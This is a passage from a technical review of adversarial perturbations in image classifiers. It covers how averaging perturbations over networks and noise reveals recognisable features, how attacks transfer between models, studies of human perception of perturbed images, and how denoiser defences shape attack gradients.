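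In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks of the same design with and without adversarial images and computed gradient maps the same way for both. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. Average sparsity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps also became less stable in one respect, since they could change noticeably when the network's output hardly did. These results support the view that training determines much of a gradient's appearance, though the study did not test training on noisy images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still adds adversarial training to the classifier it uses for guidance, for the reasons Kawar and colleagues gave.

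### Ordinary networks on noisy images

A recognisable perturbation computed for a noise-trained network is good evidence of the features that network uses. Noise hid the fine detail in its training images, and both the theory and the CIFAR-10 measurements indicate that the network's gradients then follow broader, more meaningful features. The perturbation does not show whether an ordinary network trained on the same photographs uses those features too. In the template example, two classifiers agree on every clean image, but the gradient of one is an image of a shark and the gradient of the other is mostly static.

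An ordinary network is difficult to test directly at σ = 0.5 because it may hardly work there. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained two networks of the same design to classify photographs of faces as female or not, one on clean images and one on noisy images. They then tested both while adding noise in 400 steps. The clean-trained network's accuracy had fallen to chance before step 100. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, step 100 corresponds to a σ of about 0.27 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a similar comparison, *GradCheck* (2024) reports that a clean-trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 26.65% across a range of noise levels. A noise-trained network of the same design scored 64.1% on the noisy images and still exceeded 99% on clean ones.

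The clean-trained face classifier's gradients also changed much more from one noise step to the next. Vaeth and colleagues stabilised them by denoising each image before classifying it and keeping a running average of the gradients over successive steps. For the first half of the noise steps, this made them about as stable as the noise-trained network's gradients. Averaging therefore helped an ordinary network, but the denoiser had already removed much of the noise and added its own information about what faces look like. Even a stable gradient can also look like static rather than anything recognisable.

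Without a denoiser, the averaged gradient of an ordinary network at σ = 0.5 may mostly reflect how the network responds to images it cannot classify. A much lower noise level, such as the σ = 0.02 that Menn and colleagues used, keeps the noisy copies close to images the network can classify.

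## Experiments that average perturbations from ordinary networks

Menn and colleagues kept the added noise low so that it would change the perturbations as little as possible. They suspected that the perturbations of ordinary networks already contain features people can identify, but that gradient noise obscures them. They also suspected that each network's perturbation shows only part of the object, because the network has learned only some of the useful features. If the gradient noise and the missing parts differ from network to network, averaging should cancel the noise and fill in the gaps.

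The experiment used 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as great white shark, tree frog and teapot, and 270 networks from a public collection. For each of three untargeted attacks, the average for each photograph combined 2,700 perturbations, from ten noisy copies per network. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 and a noise level of 0.02. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool used a noise level of 0.05.

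Noise can change a network's answer before an attack begins, so they corrected the outputs for each noisy copy to make every attack start from the clean photograph's scores. They also let pixel values go outside the range from 0 to 1, because clipping them would have helped make the object visible in the perturbation. With clipping, a pure white pixel can only get darker, so the perturbation there is never positive. When inverted for display, the perturbation then tends to be bright where the photograph is bright.

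### The masking and generation effects

The averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks looked like inverted copies of the photographed object. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect, because adding the perturbation lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. To display the perturbations, they flipped the sign and rescaled the values to the average brightness and spread of ImageNet photographs. In one example, DenseNet-121 labelled a photograph "tree frog" with 87.5% confidence, but labelled it "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence after they subtracted the frog-shaped pattern.

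The generation effect adds features of a different class, such as stripes that make a cat look like a tiger. It appeared mainly in targeted attacks.

Menn and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the masked objects. They divided the 200 averaged BIM perturbations into four groups and had twelve people label the perturbations in each group, choosing from the 20 classes. They dropped the highest and lowest scores in each group. The remaining participants named the original class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

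Menn and colleagues lacked the resources to test people on single-network perturbations, so they used VGG-16, a network outside the 270, to compare these with the averaged ones. VGG-16 correctly classified 56.0% of the averaged BIM perturbations and 38.0% of those from each of the other two attacks, where correct means the original image's class. Its accuracy on perturbations computed from ResNet-50 alone was between 4.5% and 5.5%, which is about chance.

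A network's labels are an imperfect substitute for human recognition. In an earlier version of the project, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn and Lee (2022) found that people had difficulty recognising averaged perturbations for CIFAR-10 cats, yet the test networks still labelled them "cat". The same networks labelled pure Gaussian noise "cat" or "bird" every time. The networks may therefore default to "cat" for images that don't resemble anything.

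### How well the averaged perturbations fool networks

Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each perturbation and changed every pixel value by 0.02, so that they could compare attacks of equal size. The table gives the accuracy under the BIM attack of four test networks that were not among the 270.

| Test network | Clean photographs | Perturbation from ResNet-50 alone | Averaged perturbation |
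|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 64.0% | 16.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

Menn and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 81.8% to 13.2% with the averaged perturbations and to 63.3% with the single-network ones. The 63.3% excludes ResNet-50, which produced the single-network perturbations. On ResNet-50 the order is reversed, because its own static-like perturbations fooled it every time and the averaged ones did not. The same happened with the other two attacks (7.0% against 18.5%, and 4.5% against 14.0%). Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on any of the networks.

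Keeping only the signs gives the faint parts of a perturbation the same weight as the strong parts, so the pattern that fooled the networks differs slightly from the picture that people named. Using the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, Menn and Lee found that the strong parts caused most of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 94% to 12% when they kept every sign, to 20% when they set all values smaller than 80% of the average magnitude to zero, and to 16% when they replaced those zeros with random signs.

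Menn and colleagues then used a dataset that marks which pixels belong to the object, and perturbed either the object or the background. Perturbing only the object left accuracy between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while perturbing only the background left it between 60.6% and 69.0%. The object covered only about 45% of the image. They take this as evidence that the identifiable features fool the networks. But they counted everything inside the object's outline as an identifiable feature, including any static there. The test shows that the networks are more sensitive to changes on the object, but a static-like perturbation might give a similar split.

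### Whether the noise produced the shapes

As a control, Menn and colleagues averaged the perturbations from the 270 networks without adding noise. The objects were still visible without noise, but fainter, and perturbing only the object or only the background gave nearly the same accuracies as before. The control averaged a tenth as many perturbations, so it can't show whether the clearer shapes obtained with noise came from the noise or from averaging more perturbations.

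They also tried two attacks that search at random instead of using gradients. The Square attack changes square patches of the image, and they averaged about 27,000 of its perturbations for each of 40 photographs. The One-pixel attack, allowed three pixels at a time, took about 80 hours of computing per photograph, so they ran it on only ten. Both produced the masking effect without added noise, so the shapes don't depend on the attack using gradients either.

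If the masking effect reflects features the networks rely on, different attacks should produce similar patterns. Menn and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated patterns and 1 for patterns that differ only in strength. Within the object's outline, the similarity between attacks was 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network, 0.40 to 0.58 after averaging over many networks, and 0.43 to 0.64 when noise was also added. Most of the increase came from averaging over networks.

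### What an average over networks keeps

An average over networks emphasises whatever the networks share, even if it plays a small part in fooling any one of them. Suppose a pattern common to all the networks makes up 1% of each perturbation's squared length, and the other 99% is unrelated from one network to the next. Averaging 270 perturbations leaves the common pattern unchanged and divides the squared length of the rest by 270, so the common pattern makes up 73% of the average's squared length.

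If the networks are also linear and each perturbation follows its network's gradient, the common pattern contributes only 1% of the score change when a network's own perturbation fools it. For perturbations of equal length, another network's perturbation changes the score 1% as much as the network's own, and the average of 270 other networks' perturbations changes it 8.6% as much. The three kinds of perturbation have the same order of effectiveness in the measured accuracies.

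The 1% is only an illustration, and the real share could be much larger. The averaged pattern fooled ResNet-50 on most photographs when enlarged to 0.02 per pixel value, so the network does respond to it. The same pattern is too faint in ResNet-50's own perturbation for VGG-16 to identify, and the experiments don't show whether it is strong enough there to change ResNet-50's answer.

The perturbations from different networks can share patterns that don't come from the photographed object. Menn and Lee saw background streaks unrelated to the image in some averaged perturbations, and were puzzled that different networks would produce similar streaks. They also saw unexplained halos around objects. In one averaged perturbation, a bird had a longer tail than it did in the photograph. Menn and Lee suggest that the perturbation may be a closer match than the photograph to what the networks respond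 to.

### Evidence for features of a new class

In the human test, participants named the class that was already in the photograph. That fits the masking effect but doesn't show that the perturbation added features of the class the network predicted. If the perturbation weakened a frog's features, the network might choose "chameleon" as the next best answer even if nothing in the perturbation resembled a chameleon.

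The evidence for added features comes from targeted attacks. Menn and colleagues show two ImageNet examples, both made with the Carlini–Wagner attack and enlarged for display. A Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target class gained orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes, and a hen with "cock" as the target gained a larger, redder crest. They chose similar classes because there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, so different networks add different features, which cancel in the average. Averaging can therefore hide or reveal recognisable features, and two examples between similar classes don't show how common the generation effect is.

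Menn and Lee also averaged perturbations for handwritten digits. They started from images of pure Gaussian noise, which contain no object to mask, and ran targeted attacks on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The perturbation from a single network was hard to read, but the average contained recognisable digits, whether the networks all received the same noise image or each received a different one. Digits are an easy case, though, because single-network perturbations sometimes already show their outlines.

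In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) perturbed photographs to fool up to 64 ordinary networks at once, with cat, car, ship, deer and bird as target classes. As they added networks, the perturbations they pictured looked more like the target class. The share of photographs that fooled networks outside the group also rose, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number attacked. The researchers suggest that attacking a larger group finds features the networks share instead of the peculiarities of a few.

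Liu and colleagues could not get these results by averaging gradients. With up to 30 networks, the gradients increasingly conflicted and cancelled out, until the attack stopped making progress. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks usually lack meaning and point in random directions. They therefore used an optimiser that searches for perturbations on which the networks agree. The target-class features in their pictures fool ordinary networks, but the optimiser favoured shared features from the start.

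### Averaging over noise within one network

Separating the effect of noise from the effect of combining networks requires averaging over noise in a single ordinary network. The 2023 paper does not include this experiment, but an appendix to Menn and Lee's earlier version does. With 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.05, the averaged perturbations contained recognisable but incomplete features and transferred weakly to other networks. At larger σ, grid patterns appeared. Noise averaging alone can therefore bring out recognisable features. Their incompleteness is consistent with the idea that each network has learned only some of the features, and the grids show that the average can also contain patterns that belong to no object.

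Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had already used noise with a single network to improve transfer. They averaged the gradient at every step of the attack, whereas Menn and Lee averaged finished perturbations, which may explain why Wu and Zhu's transfer results were much better. On ImageNet they used 20 noisy copies of each image per step, with σ = 0.059 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.059. To make the comparison fair, they ran the plain attack for 100 steps and the noise-averaged attack for five, so both computed 100 gradients.

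Perturbations from DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-152 on 50.1% of photographs with the plain attack and 80.6% with noise averaging. For perturbations from VGG-13, the rate against ResNet-152 rose from 14.3% to 33.5%. Averaging did little for perturbations from LeNet, a small network that classified only 76.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their success rate against a better network rose from 30.8% to 31.7%, since averaging can't supply shared features that the source network hasn't learned.

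Averaging over noise still helped when the attack already combined several networks. In a targeted attack on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 together, it raised the share of images for which ResNet-152 ranked the target class in its top five from 28.1% to 56.8%. Combining only two networks probably leaves much of what is peculiar to each one in the perturbation, and averaging over noise removes some of it.

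Wu and colleagues also examined what the averaging removes. For one photograph, they split ResNet-34's gradient into the noise-averaged direction and the remainder perpendicular to it. A small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's prediction. A small step in the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not. Both directions reveal a real weakness of ResNet-34, but an attacker who cares only about transfer would keep only the averaged one.

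However, transfer is an imprecise measure of shared features. With a plain iterative attack, perturbations from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9%. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity between two networks can't explain such a difference, because similarity is the same in both directions. They measured only success rates, not whether people could recognise anything in the perturbations.

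Later attacks use the same idea. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) corrects each gradient using gradients sampled near the image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many transfer attacks under the same conditions, computing perturbations on ResNet-50 and testing them on 13 targets, including ResNet-50 itself and five defences. The plain iterative attack succeeded 27.7% of the time on average. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient over to the next, raised this to 38.3%, and then adding variance tuning raised it to 52.7%.

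Variance tuning raised the success rate only from 27.4% to 30.5% against a target defended by randomised smoothing. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, so some of these successes may be errors the defended classifier would have made without the attack. The small gain may mean that smoothed classifiers rely on different features from ordinary networks, or just that they resist perturbations of this size. Either way, averaging an ordinary network's gradients doesn't make them a good substitute for a smoothed classifier's gradients.

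Transfer also depends on how far from the image the attacker samples. Wu and colleagues found that the best σ was about 0.06 for ResNet-18 and 0.08 for DenseNet-161. Less noise smoothed too little, and more noise moved the average too far from the gradient of interest. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) sampled uniformly up to a fixed distance on either side of each pixel value. Transfer to ordinary networks peaked when that distance was twice the perturbation limit. With the limit of 16/255 that Wang and colleagues used, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, close to Wu and colleagues' values. Success against adversarially trained networks kept rising beyond that point. The best noise level therefore depends on both the source and the target, and the level that transfers best may not be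 the one that best describes the source network.

### Predictive features that people do not perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain adversarial perturbations by features that people can't perceive. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to the image. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so a network will learn useful but non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse with a small perturbation. Different networks probably learn similar non-robust features from the same data, which would explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks.

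In their main experiment, they gave each training image a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as some target class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, almost every image in the new set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on this set still did well on normal, correctly labelled test images. Menn and Lee give the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 63.3%, where chance is 10%.

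Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they chose target classes at random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the new label and the network had to learn from the perturbations. In the other, they gave every image of one class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible object would consistently misclassify the test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks could learn the non-robust features even in the second version.

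Menn and colleagues reply that the perturbations contain recognisable features of the new class, which a network can learn and apply to normal images. They call this a partial explanation and accept that other factors may help perturbations work. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods such as SmoothGrad, which make explanations look sensible to people, hide features that are predictive for ordinary networks. This implies an objection to noise averaging itself, because a recognisable average would then be what remains after the procedure has removed much of what the network uses.

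A linear example shows why the relabelling experiment can't settle the matter. Let the labels y be +1 or −1 at random, let w be the weights of the original model, and let the attacker add εyw/‖w‖ to each image x. Multiplying each perturbed image by its label and averaging gives

E[ y(x + εyw/‖w‖) ] = E[yx] + εw/‖w‖ = εw/‖w‖,

because random labels have no correlation with the images and y² is always 1. A new classifier that uses this average as its weights copies the direction of w exactly. It will do as well as the original on test images whether w looks like static or like a shark. In real networks more than copying seems to be involved. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different design from the original. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, develop a theory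 of how perturbations that look like noise can contain class features for a network to learn.

The two sides also divide features differently. Suppose the images of two classes lie 0.5 on either side of a midpoint along a soft, shark-shaped pattern, and an attacker may move an image by 0.8. The attacker can reverse the feature, so it is non-robust by the formal definition, yet anyone would recognise it when enlarged. Ilyas and colleagues go beyond that definition and describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The masking and generation effects are evidence against inferring incomprehensibility from brittleness, though they don't show that every non-robust feature is recognisable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which challenges Ilyas and colleagues on other grounds, still describes these features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

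Ilyas and colleagues have further evidence that ordinary networks can be accurate without robust features. They built one training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used, and another that kept only those an ordinary network used. With ordinary training, networks trained on the first set were accurate and fairly robust, while those trained on the second were accurate but had almost no robustness. If ordinary networks relied mainly on broad, recognisable shapes, we would expect the second set to produce more robust networks.

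Neither account covers everything in a single network's perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations can exist, and cite a way to construct some that a new network can't learn anything useful from. The remainder of ResNet-34's gradient could be an example, since it fooled that network but not DenseNet-121. Averaging removes perturbations of this kind because other networks don't share the blind spot, but it can keep a shared feature that nobody recognises. A more direct test would split ordinary perturbations into the noise-averaged part and the remainder, relabel images perturbed with each, train new networks on the two sets, and compare how well they classify normal photographs.

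## What human observers see in the perturbations

Menn and colleagues asked people to name the original class from an averaged perturbation shown on its own. Other researchers added perturbations to photographs and tested whether people saw a different class. Their results depend heavily on which network produced the perturbation and how they asked the question.

### Controls in a human test

A large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a network that then labels it "dog" is correct. A large change can also cover the cat's face, so that people make more errors without seeing anything like a dog. To check for this second effect, experimenters can flip the perturbation before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but means it no longer lines up with the photograph.

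People with unlimited viewing time rarely misclassify a clear photograph, which makes a weak influence from a perturbation hard to measure. After a brief glimpse, they make mistakes even on clean images, so the experiment needs to include clean images for comparison.

The answer choices alone can also produce agreement between people and machines. If an image is an orange blur and the choices are "basketball" and "fir tree", most people will pick "basketball" without seeing a ball. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested people on an attack that changes only 2% of the pixels, near the image's border, and 87% of participants identified the machine's label at above-chance rates. Someone who barely beat chance counts toward that 87% as much as someone who was nearly always right. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can anticipate how machines will label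 adversarial images, which is a weaker claim than that people see the labeled object in them.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between participants and images. They attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement dropped to near chance when they controlled the choice of images, the labels people could choose from, the attack algorithm and the networks' training data. People seldom chose the networks' label even when several networks confidently agreed on it, especially if the other labels also matched superficial features of the image.

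Finally, an experimenter must decide whether success means that people stop naming the original class, which masking alone could cause, or that they pick the target class from a long list.

### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. Participants then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

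The perturbations came from a targeted attack on ten ImageNet networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues placed a layer in front of each network that imitates the retina by blurring the image more towards its edges. The attack's gradient passes back through this blur, which can by itself turn static into softer patterns. Noise averaging can't do this. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255 (about 0.125), six times the limit Menn and colleagues used and large enough to notice on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues kept only those that fooled all ten networks.

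People made more errors on these images than on clean ones or on ones with the perturbation flipped vertically. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appears to be the same experiment, since the design and the numbers of participants match. The perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the flipped control. The effect did not show up in everyone. Accuracy was lower than with the flipped control in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of classes they saw.

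More errors could still mean that the perturbation hid the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people photographs of other things, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes they could choose from. Neither answer was correct, so poor image quality alone would not favour either one. People chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. This preference was statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

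The short exposure limits these results to first impressions. It leaves the brain little time to use feedback from later stages of processing, which makes human vision more like a network that processes an image in a single pass. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people usually still saw the original class, making errors on 13.5% of perturbed images and 8.9% of controls. They accept that some of the original effect may have come from covering important parts of the animal, because flipping a perturbation moves it away from those parts.

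Elsayed and colleagues also informally compared perturbed versions of a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. The cat looked less like a dog when they attacked fewer networks or removed the retinal layer. This fits the finding that combining networks makes perturbations easier to recognise, but the comparison used only one hand-picked image from outside the main experiment.

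### Smaller changes without a time limit

To detect weaker influences, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck.

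With a perturbation of 2/255, people chose the version the attack predicted 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human preference grew with the size of the perturbation and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across sizes from 2/255 to 16/255. People's choices also depended on which question they were answering, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

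A direct comparison of this kind can reveal an influence far too weak to change how anyone would label the picture. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16/255.

Participants judged perturbations from a self-attention network, which compares patches across the whole image, to be more like the target class than those from a convolutional network. The self-attention perturbations had stronger edges, and participants tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had more of these edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

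### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by changing how they trained the network. They used PGD to attack an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions trained on adversarial perturbations with ℓ2 sizes of up to 1, 3 and 10. In total, 119 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and then chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The researchers estimated how often each person pressed a button at random and corrected for it.

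Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Untargeted perturbations of length 30 from the network trained at size 3 changed about 90% of category reports. Targeted perturbations of the same length led people to choose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same length limit, had no measurable effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so these effects do not depend on a very brief glimpse.

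Gaziv and colleagues estimate that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a length of 30 is less than a quarter of that distance. They also estimate that random changes of length 30 leave human recognition intact. That length is still large compared with most adversarial perturbations. The table puts the main studies on a common scale. For studies with an ℓ∞ limit, it gives the length when every pixel value changes by the full amount.

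| Perturbations | Typical change per pixel value | Length on a 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | 0.008 | 3 |
| Menn and colleagues, when fooling networks | 0.02 | 8 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest in the untimed comparisons | 0.063 | 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main result | 0.077 | 30 |
| Kaur and colleagues, smoothed classifiers | 0.10 | 40 |
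| Elsayed and colleagues, main test | 0.125 | 49 |

At smaller sizes, people were less sensitive than the networks. They typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to change their answers as often as a second network did, when that network was trained the same way from a different random start. Gaziv and colleagues report that the smallest size at which people chose the target category more than 10% of the time was 9 for the network trained at size 3 and 11 for the one trained at size 10. For the ordinary network, no size they tested reached that threshold. The units are uncertain, because they searched sizes from 0 to 30 but report 47 and 196 for two less effective methods.

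The network trained at size 3 influenced people more than those trained at size 1 or 10. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak at moderate robustness when they compared gradients with the structure of images.

The answer options affect how much these results show. When the images started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, more often than with photographs. But the images for some target classes were often unconvincing. With nine options, a few suggestive features may be enough to make one answer the best available.

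Gaziv and colleagues used the same network design, attack and size limits throughout, so training explains the difference between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They found that people ignore an ordinary network's usual perturbations, but they did not average its gradients over noise, so we don't know whether noise-averaged perturbations would affect people.

### Images on which networks disagree

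A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks confidently place in different classes. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method to compare networks as models of human vision. If network A is to answer "7" and network B "3", one can score an image x as

min( p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) ),

which is high only if both networks are confident in their different answers. An optimiser then changes the image to raise the score. Since the two networks disagree, at least one must differ from people, and the experimenter doesn't have to assume in advance what the image shows.

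Golan and colleagues tested handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Participants rated how likely each class was to be present and could rate every class zero, so they were not forced to choose one. Images designed to make two ordinary networks disagree usually looked meaningless. The adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings of the colour images better than the ordinary ones did, but less well than a network that also learned the distribution of images. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

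Images that look meaningless are a poor test of where people draw the line between two classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched for test images only among the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet, which all contained object-like shapes. They used eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship, and all six pairings of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. They kept three images for each combination of network pair and ordered class pair, 1,008 in total.

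Sixty people judged the images without a time limit, ten people per image. They chose between the two networks' answers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each network predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to set it against another network. The majority vote of the other nine people who judged the same image predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

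The four network scores had to average 50%, because every human answer matched exactly one of the two networks being compared, but none of the four stood out. A network with human-like boundaries could have matched most of the human answers in its comparisons, and in the researchers' simulations such a network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. Confusing images do not explain the result, because even when people said they were certain, the networks predicted their answers only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

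The same four networks agreed with people more often, between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time, on images made to divide other networks. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks averaged 67.3%, while two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people more often. The images were chosen because networks disagree about them, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher. Reznik and colleagues also tested no ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to people.

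### Shared features and different boundaries

A network can share enough features with people for its adversarial perturbations to influence them, and still draw its category boundaries in different places than people do. Suppose people call an image a dog whenever a feature a is positive, while a network does so whenever a + c is positive, where c is a feature that people ignore. A photograph of a cat has a = −1 and c = 0.

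An attacker who follows the network's gradient raises a and c equally. This changes the network's answer after a distance of 0.71 and people's answers after 1.41, twice as far. Gaziv and colleagues found a similar pattern.

A second network answers "dog" whenever a + d is positive, where d is another feature that people ignore. The two networks disagree about both of these images.

| Image | First network | Second network | People |
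|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1, c = 2, d = 0 | dog | cat | cat |
| a = 1, c = 0, d = −2 | dog | cat | dog |

People agree with one another on both images but with each network on only one, so each network scores 50%. A third network that relied on feature a and some unrelated feature would agree with people on both images. The real networks outside the targeted pairs agreed with people only about two thirds of the time, so features specific to a single network are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

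Adversarial training does little to prevent such disagreements because it controls a network's answers only near the training photographs. The four networks in the 2026 study were trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, a length of about 6 at most, but the generator's images could lie much further from any photograph. The type of training may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit, like those Reznik and colleagues tested, influenced people significantly less than networks trained with an ℓ2 limit.

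Recordings from monkeys also suggest that a network can be robust without being similar to biological vision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with activity in V4 and IT, two areas of the macaque visual cortex. The networks were highly consistent with one another but not with the monkeys' brains.

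### Noise training and smoothed classifiers

The robust networks in these experiments were trained adversarially, so the results are only indirect evidence about Gaussian smoothing. There appears to be no published controlled experiment in which people named what they saw in a smoothed classifier's perturbations. Kaur and colleagues judged their images only by eye. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) argues that training a network to respond smoothly is enough to make its perturbations recognisable, but its evidence is also qualitative.

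The closest human evidence comes from *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognise the object in the resulting image. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. For ordinary networks, recognition fell to near chance when the researchers matched the last layers. Adversarial training made the images significantly more recognisable, while training on random changes of the same size did not.

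This seems to be only weak evidence against noise training, because the random changes were very small. A change with an ℓ2 size of 3, for example, alters a typical pixel value by about 0.008, while smoothed classifiers usually train with σ between 0.25 and 0.5. We would expect such weak noise to have little effect, since in the earlier linear model, noise of 0.008 leaves about 98% of the weight on a pattern with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 1% at σ = 0.5.

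Feather and colleagues also compared two altered versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and had noise added to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but people recognised the images from the first more easily. A network trained with internal noise can therefore be robust without producing the most recognisable images, although these two networks differed in more than the noise.

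In another test, the researchers kept the weights of an ordinary AlexNet fixed and changed only the procedure that generated the images, adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and a limit on pixel values. These changes let people recognise more of the images, though still fewer than with an adversarially trained network.

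## When recognisable perturbations come from the defence

A defence can also make an attacker's perturbations more recognisable without changing the classifier behind it. If the defence includes a network trained on photographs, that network can add objects to the perturbations that would not appear in an attack on the classifier alone.

### A denoiser in front of a classifier

Suppose a defender keeps an ordinary classifier f and places a denoiser D in front of it, a second network trained to remove Gaussian noise from photographs. The defender adds noise to each incoming image, passes the noisy copy z to the denoiser and gives the result to the classifier. To raise one of the classifier's scores, an attacker has to differentiate through both networks. By the chain rule, the gradient at z is

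J(z)ᵀ g,

where g is the classifier's own gradient at the denoised image. J is the Jacobian of the denoiser, a table of how fast each output pixel changes with each input pixel, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.

For an ideal denoiser, we can work out J exactly. The ideal denoiser returns E[x | z], the weighted average of plausible clean images from Tweedie's formula. As before, differentiating multiplies each image's weight by (x − z)/σ². The terms containing z then cancel, which leaves

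J(z) = ( E[xxᵀ | z] − E[x | z] E[x | z]ᵀ ) / σ² = Cov(x | z) / σ².

The covariance, Cov(x | z), describes how the plausible clean images differ from one another. *EigenScore* (2025) uses this identity to estimate the size of a denoiser's error. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) extends it to higher derivatives of the denoiser, which give finer statistics of the plausible images.

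The attacker's gradient is therefore g multiplied by the covariance of natural images. If photographs vary independently along certain patterns, with a normal distribution of standard deviation s along each, the Jacobian multiplies the part of g along each pattern by s²/(s² + σ²). Noise training shrinks a linear model's weights by the same factor, but here the classifier's weights don't change.

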